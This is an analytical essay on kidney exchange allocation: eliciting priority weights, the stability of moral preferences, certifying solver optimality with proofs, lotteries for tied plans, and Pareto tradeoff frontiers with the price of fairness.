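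OPTN's process addresses the first half of Roth's objection. After the comparisons, analysts simulate the proposed weights to look for unintended effects, and the committee can revise them. The OPTN ethics committee's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* goes further, describing how a committee can start from the outcomes it wants, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list without longer journeys for organs, and have an optimizer find the weights that achieve them. It notes that ethicists may hold strong views about outcomes while knowing little about which weights would produce them. This seems better than asking people for percentages whose effects they cannot foresee. Incentives are harder to address, because a simulation will not capture their effects unless it models how doctors and families respond to the new rules.

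### Do people give the same answer twice?

All these methods assume that people have fairly settled views to report. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving the same people the same choices between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two studies, the 52 participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy cases and 86 to 88% of the time on three contested ones. Only five participants never changed an answer.

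People were inconsistent mainly where they found the choice nearly even, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They wavered more when the weights inferred from their other answers gave the two patients similar priority. On the contested cases, they also took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more tradeoffs. The researchers also trained models to predict each person's choices. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted the most than for the most stable group. Predictions for the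 unstable group generally got worse as more time passed since training.

Some participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They might have been getting tired, in which case their earlier answers should count for more, or working out what they really thought, in which case the later ones should. Keswani and colleagues point out that a record of choices cannot show which it was, because it leaves out people's reasons.

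In a separate interview study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public to explain their choices about kidney allocation. Ten applied thresholds or treated an attribute in some other way that a simple weight cannot express. For example, a person who thinks drinking matters only above a certain level has no fixed weight per drink. Some participants considered only a few attributes, and others awarded informal points. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements.

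These findings are a more serious problem for a model meant to stand in for one person's judgement than for a tie-breaking rule like that of Freedman and colleagues. Their rule scores each of the eight profiles separately, so it doesn't assume that the effects of age, drinking and cancer simply add up. Random changes of mind also tend to cancel out over 289 people, and the simulations suggest that only the resulting order matters much. But averaging doesn't remove a shift that many people share, such as a tendency to simplify when tired. The profiles also give drinking only two levels, which leaves open where the threshold lies, and a real policy would have to decide that. For a model of one person, the problem is worst in close cases, where people most need help and the model has the least information.

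### Who should set the weights

The case for asking the public is that many of these questions are not medical. Doctors know more than other people about how long a transplanted kidney will last, but Freedman and colleagues remark that medical training gives no special insight into how much it should matter that a patient has small children. Some doctors seem to agree. In an earlier study that Keswani and colleagues review in their interview paper, kidney specialists preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers.

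Committees can also weigh priorities differently from the people they serve. When OPTN ran the analytic hierarchy process for lungs in 2020, the wider transplant community gave survival after the transplant 19.4% of the weight, according to OPTN's ethics paper. The lung committee had given it 9.9%. After looking at the results, the committee repeated the exercise and settled on 12.9%. The experts' answers changed too, although the reason in their case is fairly clear.

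Defenders of committees can reply that the public often lacks the facts it needs to apply its own values. Respondents in the profile survey gave lower priority to patients with skin cancer in remission without being told the prognosis. If they were worried about survival, a dermatologist might have changed their minds. Committee members can study simulations and hear from patients before they vote, and they have to answer for the result. They can also refuse to act on a prejudice that a model trained on survey answers will reproduce.

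Surveys can address some of this. Researchers can give respondents expert advice first, and they can ask which attributes are acceptable before asking how much each should count. Freedman and colleagues asked about acceptability first, and left out race because most respondents thought it unacceptable. This screening is incomplete, since an acceptable attribute can be closely linked to an unacceptable one. The researchers presented their weights as a proof of concept, and said that a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff. In the interview study, 13 of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used carefully and with substantial human oversight.

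The surveys of kidney choices also have a gap that better samples would not fill. They ask who should get one kidney, but not the hardest question in an exchange, which is how many transplants to give up for a patient who may never get another chance. The American table allows an exchange to give up as many as 20 transplants that earn only base points for a patient at 100%, while the British ranking implies that it should give up none. Committees wrote both rules, and Freedman and colleagues avoided the question by using their scores only to break ties. A survey could ask people to choose between whole plans, such as the ones with ten and six transplants in the twelve-pair pool.

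## What a proof of optimality settles and what ties leave open

After a scheme chooses its objective, someone still has to confirm that the program found the best plan. The twelve-pair pool has only 13 feasible plans, so a reviewer could compare them all. A real pool has far too many to compare, but an overseer can often confirm that a plan is optimal without looking at the others.

As Pandey (2026) points out in *The Refutation Gap*, a claim of optimality has two parts: that a plan with a certain score exists, and that no plan scores higher. The plan itself proves the first part but is no evidence for the second. A certificate is data that proves the second part.

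### A list of prices

For the twelve-pair pool, the certificate can be a list of prices. Pair 1 costs 4, pairs 5 and 6 cost 1 each, pair 7 costs 4, and the other eight pairs cost nothing. The check compares what each exchange yields with what its pairs cost:

| Exchange | Transplants | Total price of its pairs |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4} | 4 | 4 |
| {5,6} | 2 | 2 |
| {7,8,9,10} | 4 | 4 |
| {1,5,H1} | 3 | 5 |
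| {6,7,H2} | 3 | 5 |

Each pair has a nonnegative weight, and no exchange yields more transplants than the total weight of its pairs. The weights of all twelve pairs add up to 10. Since a plan uses each pair at most once, it can't yield more than ten transplants, so the plan with ten is optimal.

This check requires one comparison per exchange, so a pool with 2,760 possible cycles would need only 2,760 comparisons, however many plans those cycles could be combined into. The checker doesn't need to know how the solver found the prices, because wrong prices would fail the test. (The same prices help to predict how the best total would respond to a change in the constraints.) The checker does need the full list of exchanges, which an auditor could have but H1 could not, because the list depends on everyone's medical data.

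### Where prices fall short

Suppose the scheme adds a rule that at least one hard-to-match patient must receive a transplant, written *d* + *e* ≥ 1 in the integer program. The best total is now 7, but no list of prices can prove that 7 is the best.

A price argument only adds up constraints, so it applies equally to plans that carry out fractions of exchanges. Carrying out half of each of the five exchanges would satisfy every constraint, including the new one, since half of H1 and half of H2 add up to one patient. That imaginary plan scores (4 + 2 + 4 + 3 + 3)/2 = 8, so prices alone cannot bring the limit below 8. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) lists soundness and completeness among the properties a good kind of certificate should have. Price lists are sound, because no false claim can pass the check, but they are not complete for integer programs,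 because some optimal plans have no price list that proves them optimal.

To prove that 7 is the limit, the argument has to use the fact that exchanges are all or nothing:

```
pair 5                           b + d ≤ 1
pair 6                           b + e ≤ 1
add the two lines                2b + d + e ≤ 2
subtract the rule d + e ≥ 1      2b ≤ 1
b must be 0 or 1                 b = 0
```

So {5,6} cannot go ahead. With *b* ruled out, a weighted sum of the constraints can again prove the bound. Four times the constraint for pair 1 plus four times the constraint for pair 7 gives 4*a* + 4*c* + 4*d* + 4*e* ≤ 8. Subtracting the new rule leaves 4*a* + 4*c* + 3*d* + 3*e* ≤ 7, and the left side is now the number of transplants.

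Rounding *b* down to 0 is a cutting plane, a deduction that removes fractional plans without removing any real one. Solvers also split a problem into cases, such as whether H1 receives a transplant, and find a limit for each.

A solver that runs out of time partway through this work has the best plan it has found so far and a proven limit on the score. The optimality gap is the difference between that plan's score and the limit. If the solver had found a plan with 7 transplants but had only proved a limit of 8, the gap would be one transplant, even though the plan was already optimal. The gap is the most that another plan could improve the score, and a better plan may not exist. It is harder to interpret when the objective mixes several considerations. Under the American points table, the same gap could mean many ordinary transplants or a single one for a very hard-to-match patient.

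### Solvers that keep a record

When a solver reports a gap of zero, it is usually right, but not always. In tests for *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, wrongly reported optimality nine times on four problems. A version of the solver SCIP that uses exact arithmetic gave four wrong results. Proof logging revealed the errors.

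A proof-logging solver records its deductions as it works. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* (Koops, 2025) describes how the user gives a separate checking program the original problem, the answer and the proof, and the checker tests whether the proof supports the answer. The checker does no searching, so it can be much simpler than the solver.

One such checker is VeriPB, for problems whose variables are all yes or no. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) sets out its basic rules, which include the moves in the proof above: adding constraints together, and dividing one by a whole number and rounding. For more assurance, users can run CakePB, which *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) describes as a formally verified backend, meaning that the checker itself comes with a mathematical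 proof that it works correctly.

Logging and checking proofs used to take prohibitively long. Koops, Le Berre and colleagues report that logging could make a solver more than ten times slower, and that checking could take about a thousand times as long as solving. Their 2025 work on two leading solvers brought these overheads close to those for SAT, the simpler problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. For SAT, Koops reports that logging takes about 10% of solving time or less, and checking takes up to about ten times as long as solving.

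Other recent results are in the same range. In the hitting-set tests, the best proof-logging method solved 741 problems, compared with 746 without logging. Logging added 10.7% to the running time in the median case and doubled it at the 90th percentile. Checking typically took about six times as long as solving, and 712 of the proofs passed within a ten-hour limit. Pandey certified 121 results about the smallest circuits for certain calculations, ten by a simple counting argument and the rest with logged proofs. The median proof was 1.1 megabytes and checking took 1.9 times as long as solving, but the largest proof was 301 megabytes and took over seven minutes to check.

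This overhead would hardly matter to a kidney exchange programme that runs four times a year. The 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, a contest between solvers, has a track that requires certificates of optimality. A bigger limitation is that a certificate may not cover the whole solving process. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a general integer-programming solver that can produce certificates, with an overhead no greater than the solving time. But SCIP's certificates don't cover presolving, the first stage, in which it simplifies the problem. If SCIP mistakenly dropped a possible exchange during presolving, the certificate would still pass.

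A plan may still be optimal when the checker rejects its proof, so an overseer should treat a rejection as a reason to investigate. Pandey found that the checker rejected proofs from one solver when he ran that solver through a standard interface, while proofs from another passed. Four other proofs seemed too hard to check until an audit showed that his own time limits were the cause.

Even a perfect proof only covers the problem that the operator gave to the solver. *PBLean* (2026), which describes a tool for checking VeriPB proofs in the proof assistant Lean, notes that a certificate "says nothing about whether those constraints correctly model the intended problem." A solver given the wrong cap on cycle length could still produce a valid certificate. *RPX* (2026), which certifies that two versions of an integer program are properly related, likewise leaves the translation from a written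 policy to separate validation. Someone has to read both the policy and the program and compare them.

### Two best plans

The proof that 7 is the limit under the new rule doesn't determine who gets a transplant. One plan with seven transplants uses {1,5,H1} and {7,8,9,10}, and another uses {1,2,3,4} and {6,7,H2}. Pairs 1 and 7 are in both. Whether the other ten patients receive transplants depends on which plan the program returns. The first includes H1 and the patients in pairs 5, 8, 9 and 10, and the second includes H2 and the patients in pairs 2, 3, 4 and 6. The policy gives no reason to prefer either plan. In a similar example, Freedman and colleagues remark that the choice "depends on details of the solver."

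Those details can favour the same people every time. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school with three places and five applicants, two of them twins who will only enrol together. The school can fill its places with the three other children, or with the twins and any one of the three, so there are four optimal plans. In the paper's tests, Gurobi and another commercial solver, CPLEX, always left out the twins under default settings, whatever order the applicants were entered in.

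Solvers may also discard tied plans to save time. If two plans have equal scores, a program looking for one optimum can ignore the second, and a proof log can show that this doesn't affect the best score. But this shortcut may eliminate every plan that includes H2. Demeulemeester and colleagues therefore warn against such shortcuts when the choice between optimal plans matters.

Ties are common in kidney exchange. Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues, in *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs*, counted the optimal plans in simulated pools with cycles and chains of up to three. These are the averages for pools based on American data:

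| | Pool of 20 | Pool of 40 | Pool of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with the most transplants | 256 | 220,181 | 788,673 |
| Different sets of patients those plans serve | 31 | 2,522 | 10,953 |
| Optimal plans after adding further criteria | 76 | 54,012 | 42,478 |

The averages for larger pools are rough, because the count was unfinished after 30 minutes in about half of them. The further criteria concerned the number of cycles and the backup exchanges within them, much like the goals that Britain ranks below the total number of transplants. Many ties remain even after such goals are added. A points score with finer distinctions, like the one Britain uses last, would settle more of them.

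### Choosing by lottery

One response is to choose among the optimal plans by lottery. A patient's chance of a transplant is then the sum of the probabilities the lottery gives to the plans that include them. In the twelve-pair pool, a fair coin gives H1, H2 and the eight other affected patients a one-half chance each.

Giving every optimal plan the same probability can be unfair. In the school example, the twins are in three of the four optimal plans and each of the other children is in two, so the twins would have a 75% chance and the others 50%. If the school instead gives a 40% probability to the plan without the twins and 20% to each of the other three, every child has a 60% chance.

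Perfect equality is often impossible. A common alternative is the leximin rule, which makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. A program can find the lottery that satisfies this rule without listing every optimal plan. It starts with a few plans and works out the best probabilities for them. It then gives most weight to the patients whose low chances limit the result and runs the optimizer again to find another optimal plan that serves as many of them as possible. If the new plan helps, the program adds it to the lottery and repeats the process.

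Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, tried a leximin lottery on 25 pools drawn from an American exchange's records, each with 200 pairs and ten donors who had no patient in the scheme. The lottery gave pairs that the solver would almost always leave out about a one-in-five chance of being included, without reducing the total number of transplants. Finding the lottery for one pool took about ten seconds on a laptop.

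The paper also simulates 25 monthly rounds, using an objective based on American points. The average wait for a match fell from 3.71 rounds to 3.52, and about the same number of pairs were matched. The averages leave out pairs that never matched, which may include the people who were worst off.

Simply shuffling the order in which the solver received the problem reduced waiting almost as much, to 3.53 rounds. Shuffling did much worse in tests by Demeulemeester and colleagues, who measured the chance of the patient with the lowest chance. In almost all their pools of 70 pairs, that patient's chance was less than 5% of what the best lottery could offer. The studies used different pools and formulations, but their different measures probably explain part of the disagreement, since shuffling can improve most people's chances and still leave a few with almost none.

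Random serial dictatorship, another simple method, did better. The program puts patients in a random order and, for each in turn, discards the remaining plans that leave that patient out, unless that would discard every plan. In a scheme that maximizes the number of transplants, the optimizer can do this in one run by adding bonuses of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to the patients in that order. The bonuses add up to less than 1, so they cannot outweigh a transplant. In the same tests, the worst-off patient's chance was always at least 40% of the best possible, and the program took about as long as it would to find a single plan.

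### Plans that are almost as good

None of these lotteries would help H1 and H2 under the original objective, because the only plan with ten transplants leaves them out. To give them a chance, a lottery would have to include slightly worse plans.

The number of possible plans grows quickly when they no longer have to achieve the maximum number of transplants. In one pool of 40 that Farnadi and colleagues examined, relaxing this requirement raised the number from 164 to 213,250. More patients also have some chance of a transplant. In pools of 70, 98 to 99% of patients appeared in at least one plan with no more than one transplant fewer than the maximum, and allowing three fewer included everyone.

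Chang and colleagues prove that if cycles contain at most three pairs, including any patient who belongs to some cycle means giving up at most three transplants. The patient's two partners may have to leave other cycles, each of which has two more pairs. Those four pairs lose their transplants and the new patient gains one, for a net loss of three. With a cap of four, the net loss could reach eight, though including H1 in the twelve-pair pool means giving up only three transplants.

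A lottery can spread that loss. If the scheme picks the plan with six transplants a quarter of the time and the plan with ten otherwise, H1 and H2 each have a one-in-four chance of a transplant, and the average is nine transplants. *Adaptation, Comparison and Practical Implementation of Fairness Schemes in Kidney Exchange Programs* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2022) develops lotteries of this kind, which balance the expected number of transplants against a measure of fairness. Somebody still has to decide how many expected transplants to give up for fairness, just as somebody has to set the weights in a points table.

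Near-optimal plans are harder to identify when the objective relies on predictions. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a hospital choosing from 1,000 patients for a care programme meant for people who would have chronic illnesses the following year. They trained many prediction models with almost equal accuracy and let each choose the patients it rated most likely to qualify. Any two models gave a patient the same result about 95% of the time, and every model from a given training method missed the same 10 to 30% of qualifying patients. Among possible selections with the same proportion of qualifying patients, agreement was only about 75%. The hospital could not have listed those selections beforehand because it didn't know who would fall ill, whereas a kidney exchange can find tied plans before it chooses one.

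The researchers also tested a partial lottery, which gave three-quarters of the places to the patients with the highest predictions and drew the rest from those next in line. When 55% of patients qualified and there were places for a quarter of them, about 95% of the people selected qualified, with or without the lottery. With places for half, the lottery lowered that share from about 90% to 88.5%. How much randomizing lowers the share thus depends on how much the people near the cutoff actually differ.

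### A draw or a reason

The main argument for a lottery is that people with equally good claims should have equal chances. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite research suggesting that people will accept a fair procedure in place of a fair outcome. But some of that research comes from experimental games, and a patient who misses out on a kidney in a lottery may feel differently.

Lotteries also make it easier to learn from the results. If a fair coin decides between H1 and H2, their earlier health cannot explain who wins. Over many such draws, researchers could measure how much an earlier transplant helps by comparing winners and losers, as they have done with lottery numbers in school admissions. The scheme would have to record each patient's chance of winning before the draw, because a fair comparison must account for differences in those chances.

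But a lottery gives the loser no reason based on their case. If the rule favours whoever has waited longest, H2 can learn that H1 registered earlier, check the dates and appeal if one is wrong. A committee can also debate such a rule in advance. With a lottery, H2 has to trust that nobody repeated the draw until a preferred patient won. The operator can reduce that worry by choosing the source of the random numbers before the pool closes and letting an auditor rerun the draw.

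Explicit rules can place the same people last every time, as the survey-based weights for age and drinking would, but they can also spread opportunities more evenly. Britain gives patients points for earlier matching runs, so someone who loses one tie is better placed in the next. *Fairness Without Discrimination* proposes prioritizing pairs according to how likely ordinary optimization is to include them, and reports a high degree of parity without a loss in expected utility. Both methods still give each patient a reason for the outcome.

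An explicit rule therefore seems better wherever a committee has a reason it would defend to the patient who loses. A lottery is better for the remaining ties, since inventing a reason would only hide an arbitrary choice. If H1 has waited two years longer than H2, the scheme can choose H1 and give that as the reason. If they registered in the same week and nothing else separates them, it should toss a coin. Leaving the choice to the solver's default settings would not give H2 an equal chance or a reason for losing.

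## Tradeoff frontiers

If a scheme has no reason to prefer H1 or H2, it can toss a coin. Choosing between a plan with ten transplants that includes neither patient and a plan with six that includes both is a different kind of problem, and a committee facing it will want to know what other plans are possible. It doesn't need to see every feasible plan, because most are worse than another in every way that matters.

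One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose the twelve-pair scheme has two goals, the total number of transplants and the number of hard-to-match patients served. Carrying out only {1,2,3,4} and {7,8,9,10} gives eight transplants and serves neither H1 nor H2. Adding {5,6} gives ten transplants and still serves neither, so the larger plan dominates the smaller one. The tradeoff frontier, or Pareto frontier, is the set of plans that no feasible plan dominates. Four of this pool's 13 feasible plans are on the frontier, and those four give three combinations: ten transplants with no hard-to-match patient, seven with one, and six with two.

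### A compromise that no weight can reach

A simple way to look for the frontier is to weight the goals, find the best plan, change the weights and repeat. With the bonus *B* for each hard-to-match patient, the middle combination scores 7 + *B*, against 10 and 6 + 2*B* for the other two:

| Bonus | Ten transplants, neither patient | Seven transplants, one patient | Six transplants, both patients |
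|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | 14 |

The plan with seven transplants beats the plan with ten only if the bonus *B* is more than 3, and beats the plan with six only if *B* is less than 1. No bonus satisfies both conditions, so the program jumps from ten transplants to six as *B* rises past 2. A committee could try every bonus from 0 to 1,000, see only those two plans, and reasonably conclude that it had to help both hard-to-match patients or neither.

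On a graph, a straight line from the plan with ten transplants to the plan with six passes through eight transplants at one hard-to-match patient. The plans with seven fall below that line, and a weighted sum never selects a point below such a line. *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2019) calls a plan supported if it is optimal for some set of positive weights. The plans with seven are on the frontier but unsupported. In integer problems with several goals, most of the frontier may be unsupported, according to *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019). *A Multi-objective Perspective on the Cable-Trench Problem* (2023) describes the same failure in network design, where planners trade the length of the cables against the length of the trenches that hold them.

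The other standard method, called the epsilon-constraint method, sets a floor on one goal and optimizes the other. The rule *d* + *e* ≥ 1 from the cutting-plane proof sets a floor of one hard-to-match patient, and the program then finds a plan with seven transplants. Raising the floor to two gives the plan with six transplants, and no plan meets a floor of three. With two goals, this method can find every point on the frontier, as *Branch-and-bound for biobjective mixed-integer linear programming* (2017) notes.

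To find the whole frontier, the program first maximizes transplants without a floor on the number of hard-to-match patients. It then sets the floor one above the number in the plan it has just found, and repeats until no plan qualifies. Each step needs a second search, which holds the transplant total fixed and maximizes the number of hard-to-match patients. Suppose the pool had another plan with ten transplants, one of them for H1. Without the second search, the program might return the plan without H1, which the other dominates. *A multi-objective mixed integer linear programming model for supply chain planning* (2024) includes this second search. For larger problems, the paper uses only 11 evenly spaced limits, which saves time but can skip points.

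Floors also have drawbacks. A committee that sets one too high gets no plan, as *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) warns. Plans with floors can also be harder to compute. Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm explain in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange* (2014) that the American exchange's solver considered possible exchanges as needed instead of listing them all. Changing the weights did not affect that method, but a floor on the whole plan would have made the search for each new exchange much slower. The preference for points may therefore be partly due to the software.

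Lotteries also offer a reasonable defence of weights. A fair coin toss between the ten-transplant and six-transplant plans gives an average of eight transplants and one hard-to-match patient, which is better than the plan with seven and one. A committee that accepts lotteries therefore loses nothing on average by ignoring unsupported plans. But half the time, the coin would leave out both H1 and H2. The average matters less to these two patients, who may not be well enough for the next run, than it does to a scheme that makes many similar choices.

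### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the share of the best possible total that a scheme gives up by following a fairer rule:

```
price of fairness  =  (best total − total under the fairer rule) / best total
```

In the twelve-pair pool, the loss is 30% when one of the two hard-to-match patients is served and 40% when both are. These figures are high because the example is small and designed to be difficult.

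Dickerson and colleagues proved that the loss is much smaller in a standard mathematical model of very large pools. Even a rule that serves as many hard-to-match patients as possible reduces the number of transplants by at most 2/33, or about 6%. With the US distribution of blood types, the limit is about 1.5%. In such a pool, the plan with the most transplants can include nearly all the hard-to-match patients. The exceptions are type O patients with type AB donors, and including each of them reduces the total by one transplant.

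The researchers then applied the same rule to 73 matching runs of the American exchange between 2010 and 2013. The number of patients matched fell by 4.09% on average and by 33% in the worst run, though it did not fall in about half the runs. Because the runs were small, the average loss was only 0.55 patients, and the largest loss was four.

One reason for the difference is that the theorem assumes more than 60% of pairs are easy to match, whereas roughly 60% of the American pool was hard to match. That can't be the only reason, because simulated pools with the exchange's mix of patients lost only about 2% on average. McElfresh and Dickerson (2017), in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, note that real pools also have fewer compatible matches, spread less evenly, than the model assumes.

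A rule that favors hard-to-match patients can reduce the number of transplants even more when matches can fail. When Dickerson and colleagues gave some matches a much higher chance of failure than others, a few runs lost nearly all their expected transplants because the rule forced the optimizer to choose exchanges that included hard-to-match patients but would probably never take place.

McElfresh and Dickerson extended the theory to chains, which don't raise the 2/33 limit. The price of fairness falls to zero once the pool has more than one donor without a patient for every eight pairs. But they proved that in an unfavourable pool with a cap of *L* pairs per cycle, it can reach (*L* − 2)/*L*, which is a third for a cap of three and half for a cap of four. It could reach half if the only way to serve a hard-to-match patient were a two-way swap that broke up a four-way exchange.

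To limit such losses, they proposed a hybrid rule. It favours hard-to-match patients while the gap between the numbers of ordinary and hard-to-match patients served is within a set limit, and otherwise maximizes the total. On 314 American matching runs, a version with a guaranteed maximum loss of 20% stayed within that bound, but in the worst cases it served no hard-to-match patients. A floor has the opposite weakness, because it guarantees them a share however far the total falls. The hybrid rule also never selects the seven-transplant compromise in the twelve-pair pool. Its scoring formula selects ten transplants when the limit is below 6 and six when it is above.

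### Displays for two goals and for many

With two goals, a scatter plot can show the whole frontier. Dickerson and colleagues plotted one for the American exchange by gradually raising the bonus for hard-to-match patients. The frontier runs from roughly 9.9 transplants per run, including 2.9 for hard-to-match patients, to about 9.3, including 3.8. A committee could quickly see that matching nearly one more hard-to-match patient per run reduces the total by a little over half a transplant. But since the researchers varied only the weights, the plot would leave out any compromise like the plans with seven transplants.

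A scatter plot also shows plans with equal totals as a single point. In the twelve-pair pool, the point for seven transplants hides the choice between H1 and H2.

Adding goals makes the frontier larger, because a plan needs to beat a rival on only one goal to avoid being dominated by it. In a management example with four goals, *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) found between 127 and 149 undominated options, depending on the circumstances. Managers still had most of the difficult decision to make after the dominated options were removed.

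One way to plot many goals is to draw a scatter plot for each pair. With *m* goals this takes *m*(*m* − 1)/2 plots, as *Visualisation of Pareto Front Approximation* (2019) points out, so four goals need six plots and eight need 28. A plan can look inferior in one plot because its advantage is on a goal that the plot omits. *An Exploratory Study on Visual Exploration of Model Simulations* (2019) notes that users of such plots cannot see all the dominance relations at once. That study gave experts a large display for problems with up to eight goals.

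Parallel coordinates fit everything into one chart. Each goal has a vertical axis, and a line joins each plan's values across the axes. *How to Read Many-Objective Solution Sets in Parallel Coordinates* (2017) illustrates this with three options:

| Option | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 15 | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| *b* | 10 | 18 | 2 | 30 |
| *c* | 20 | 5 | 32 | 20 |

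If lower values are better, *b* dominates *a*, and its line stays below *a*'s on every axis. *b* and *c* are each better on two goals, and their lines cross between every two neighbouring axes. The order of the axes affects what people notice, because only three of the six pairs formed by the four goals are next to each other on the chart. With 149 lines, the crossings would be hard to follow.

Software can shorten the list of options before a person reviews it. The method in *Approximate Pareto Frontiers for Submodular Utility and Cost Tradeoffs* (2026) picks a small representative set, with more options where the frontier is steep and a small change in cost makes a large difference in utility.

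In interactive navigation, the user looks at one plan, asks for a change and gets another, without seeing the whole frontier. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) reviews several versions. In the reference-point method, the user names a target for each goal. In NIMBUS, the user marks each goal as one to improve, keep or allow to get worse. NAUTILUS begins with a poor plan and improves it step by step, so the user sees when a gain on one goal starts to require a loss on another. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes a tool for exploring the frontier, which helped shape the American rules for allocating donor lungs. School districts have explored timetables in a similar way.

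Users may never learn about options they didn't request. In Ceyhan's example, a language model takes requests about delivery plans that differ in cost and speed. Ten of the 14 available plans are undominated. The user first asks for a balance between cost and speed and gets a plan that costs €9,000 and takes 36 minutes, then asks for something around 30 minutes and gets one that costs €25,000 and takes 34. The program describes this as the result of searching as close as possible to the target, although a plan that takes exactly 30 minutes exists, at €100,000. The user might well have rejected that price, but never saw it. A full list would also have shown that the cheapest plan saves only 50 cents over one that is ten minutes faster.

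### Do people choose better with them?

User studies have found little difference between the types of chart. Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2018), in *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, compared parallel coordinates, grids of scatter plots and ordinary tables. They first tested whether participants understood the displays, then asked them to choose holiday packages. They measured accuracy by how well each choice matched what the participant had said about each attribute's importance. The three displays did about equally well on most measures, but people decided faster with tables.

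*Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* tested parallel coordinates, heat maps, radar charts and grids of scatter plots. Accuracy was similar for all four, but heat maps gave the fastest decisions. People were more accurate when they saw fewer options and considered fewer attributes. For a committee, shortening the list of options probably matters more than the choice of chart, and a table of five plans may be enough.

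Neither comparison tests whether a committee that sees a frontier decides better than one that only adjusts weights. Oral, Chawla and colleagues (2023), in *From Information to Choice*, make a related distinction between helping people explore information and helping them choose. Using stated preferences as the standard is also a problem. If someone changes their mind after seeing what a priority means giving up, that change counts as a mistake, though it may be the main benefit of looking at the options.

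The case for frontiers therefore rests more on argument than on experiments. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that preferences stated before optimization can be misleading because people don't yet know what is feasible. Ceyhan adds that weights are hard to interpret when goals have different units and scales. He tested his own system with an AI program that had a hidden set of preferences, not with people, so how officials would do is still unknown. The program needed to look at fewer plans than it did with established interactive methods, but the quality of its final choices was less consistent.

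### What the axes leave out

Choosing the goals is a moral decision. A chart of total transplants against transplants for hard-to-match patients omits patients who will soon be too ill for surgery. *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange* (2019) argues that giving strict priority to hard-to-match patients may disadvantage these time-critical patients, and a committee using the chart would not see this effect. The term "price of fairness" is similarly biased because it implies that the largest total is the normal state and anything else is a loss. One could equally count every transplant that hard-to-match patients could have had as a loss under the plan with ten transplants.

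Pregnancy can make women harder to match with a kidney donor. Zhang, Dai and Li (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation*, warn that a scheme giving men and women equal overall chances would therefore have to favour hard-to-match women, which could disadvantage hard-to-match men. They propose comparing groups only among patients who are similarly hard to match. In simulations that applied this idea to white and non-white patients, a strict version fell about 6.3% short of the best total and a looser one about 0.7%.

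A single weighted score involves the same moral choices as a tradeoff frontier, but the frontier at least shows them on labelled axes, where people can object to them. A committee can easily add an axis for time-critical patients, but each new axis tends to leave more undominated plans, which makes the choice harder. The committee therefore can't include every goal that somebody cares about, and has to debate which axes to use before anyone draws the chart.

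Group totals also don't show who gains and who loses within each group. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, studies regions that merge their waiting lists for organs from deceased donors. Merging saves organs that would be wasted for lack of a suitable local patient. But a policy that treats all patients equally can send so many organs away from a region with plenty of donors that its patients do worse than before. Okada's solution is a floor that guarantees each region at least what it would achieve alone. Floors can protect any group that someone has identified. For individuals within a group, a committee can list the plans that produce the chosen point on the frontier and choose among them by a rule or a lottery, such as the one Chang and colleagues tested.

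A more technical worry is that the frontier depends on the model that produced it. The one for the twelve-pair pool assumes that every planned transplant takes place. Suppose instead that each has the same independent chance of being possible, and that one failure stops the whole exchange. The expected numbers of transplants are then:

| Chance for each transplant | Plan with ten | Plans with seven | Plan with six |
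|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 70% | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

At a 70% chance, the plan with six is expected to produce more transplants than either plan with seven, and twice as many for hard-to-match patients. It dominates both, so the compromise that the floor method found is no longer on the frontier. This happens whenever the chance is below 75%, because four-way exchanges fail more often than three-way ones.

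Analysts can deal with this by redrawing the frontier under several plausible assumptions and telling the committee which plans stay on it. They can also identify conclusions that don't depend on the doubtful assumptions. Okada's calculations treat all organs as one type and all patients as equally likely to be compatible, and he doesn't know how to compute the frontier without such simplifications. But a merged system could always copy what the separate regions did and also use the organs they would have discarded. So merging can leave every region at least as well off, even if nobody can calculate the exact frontier.

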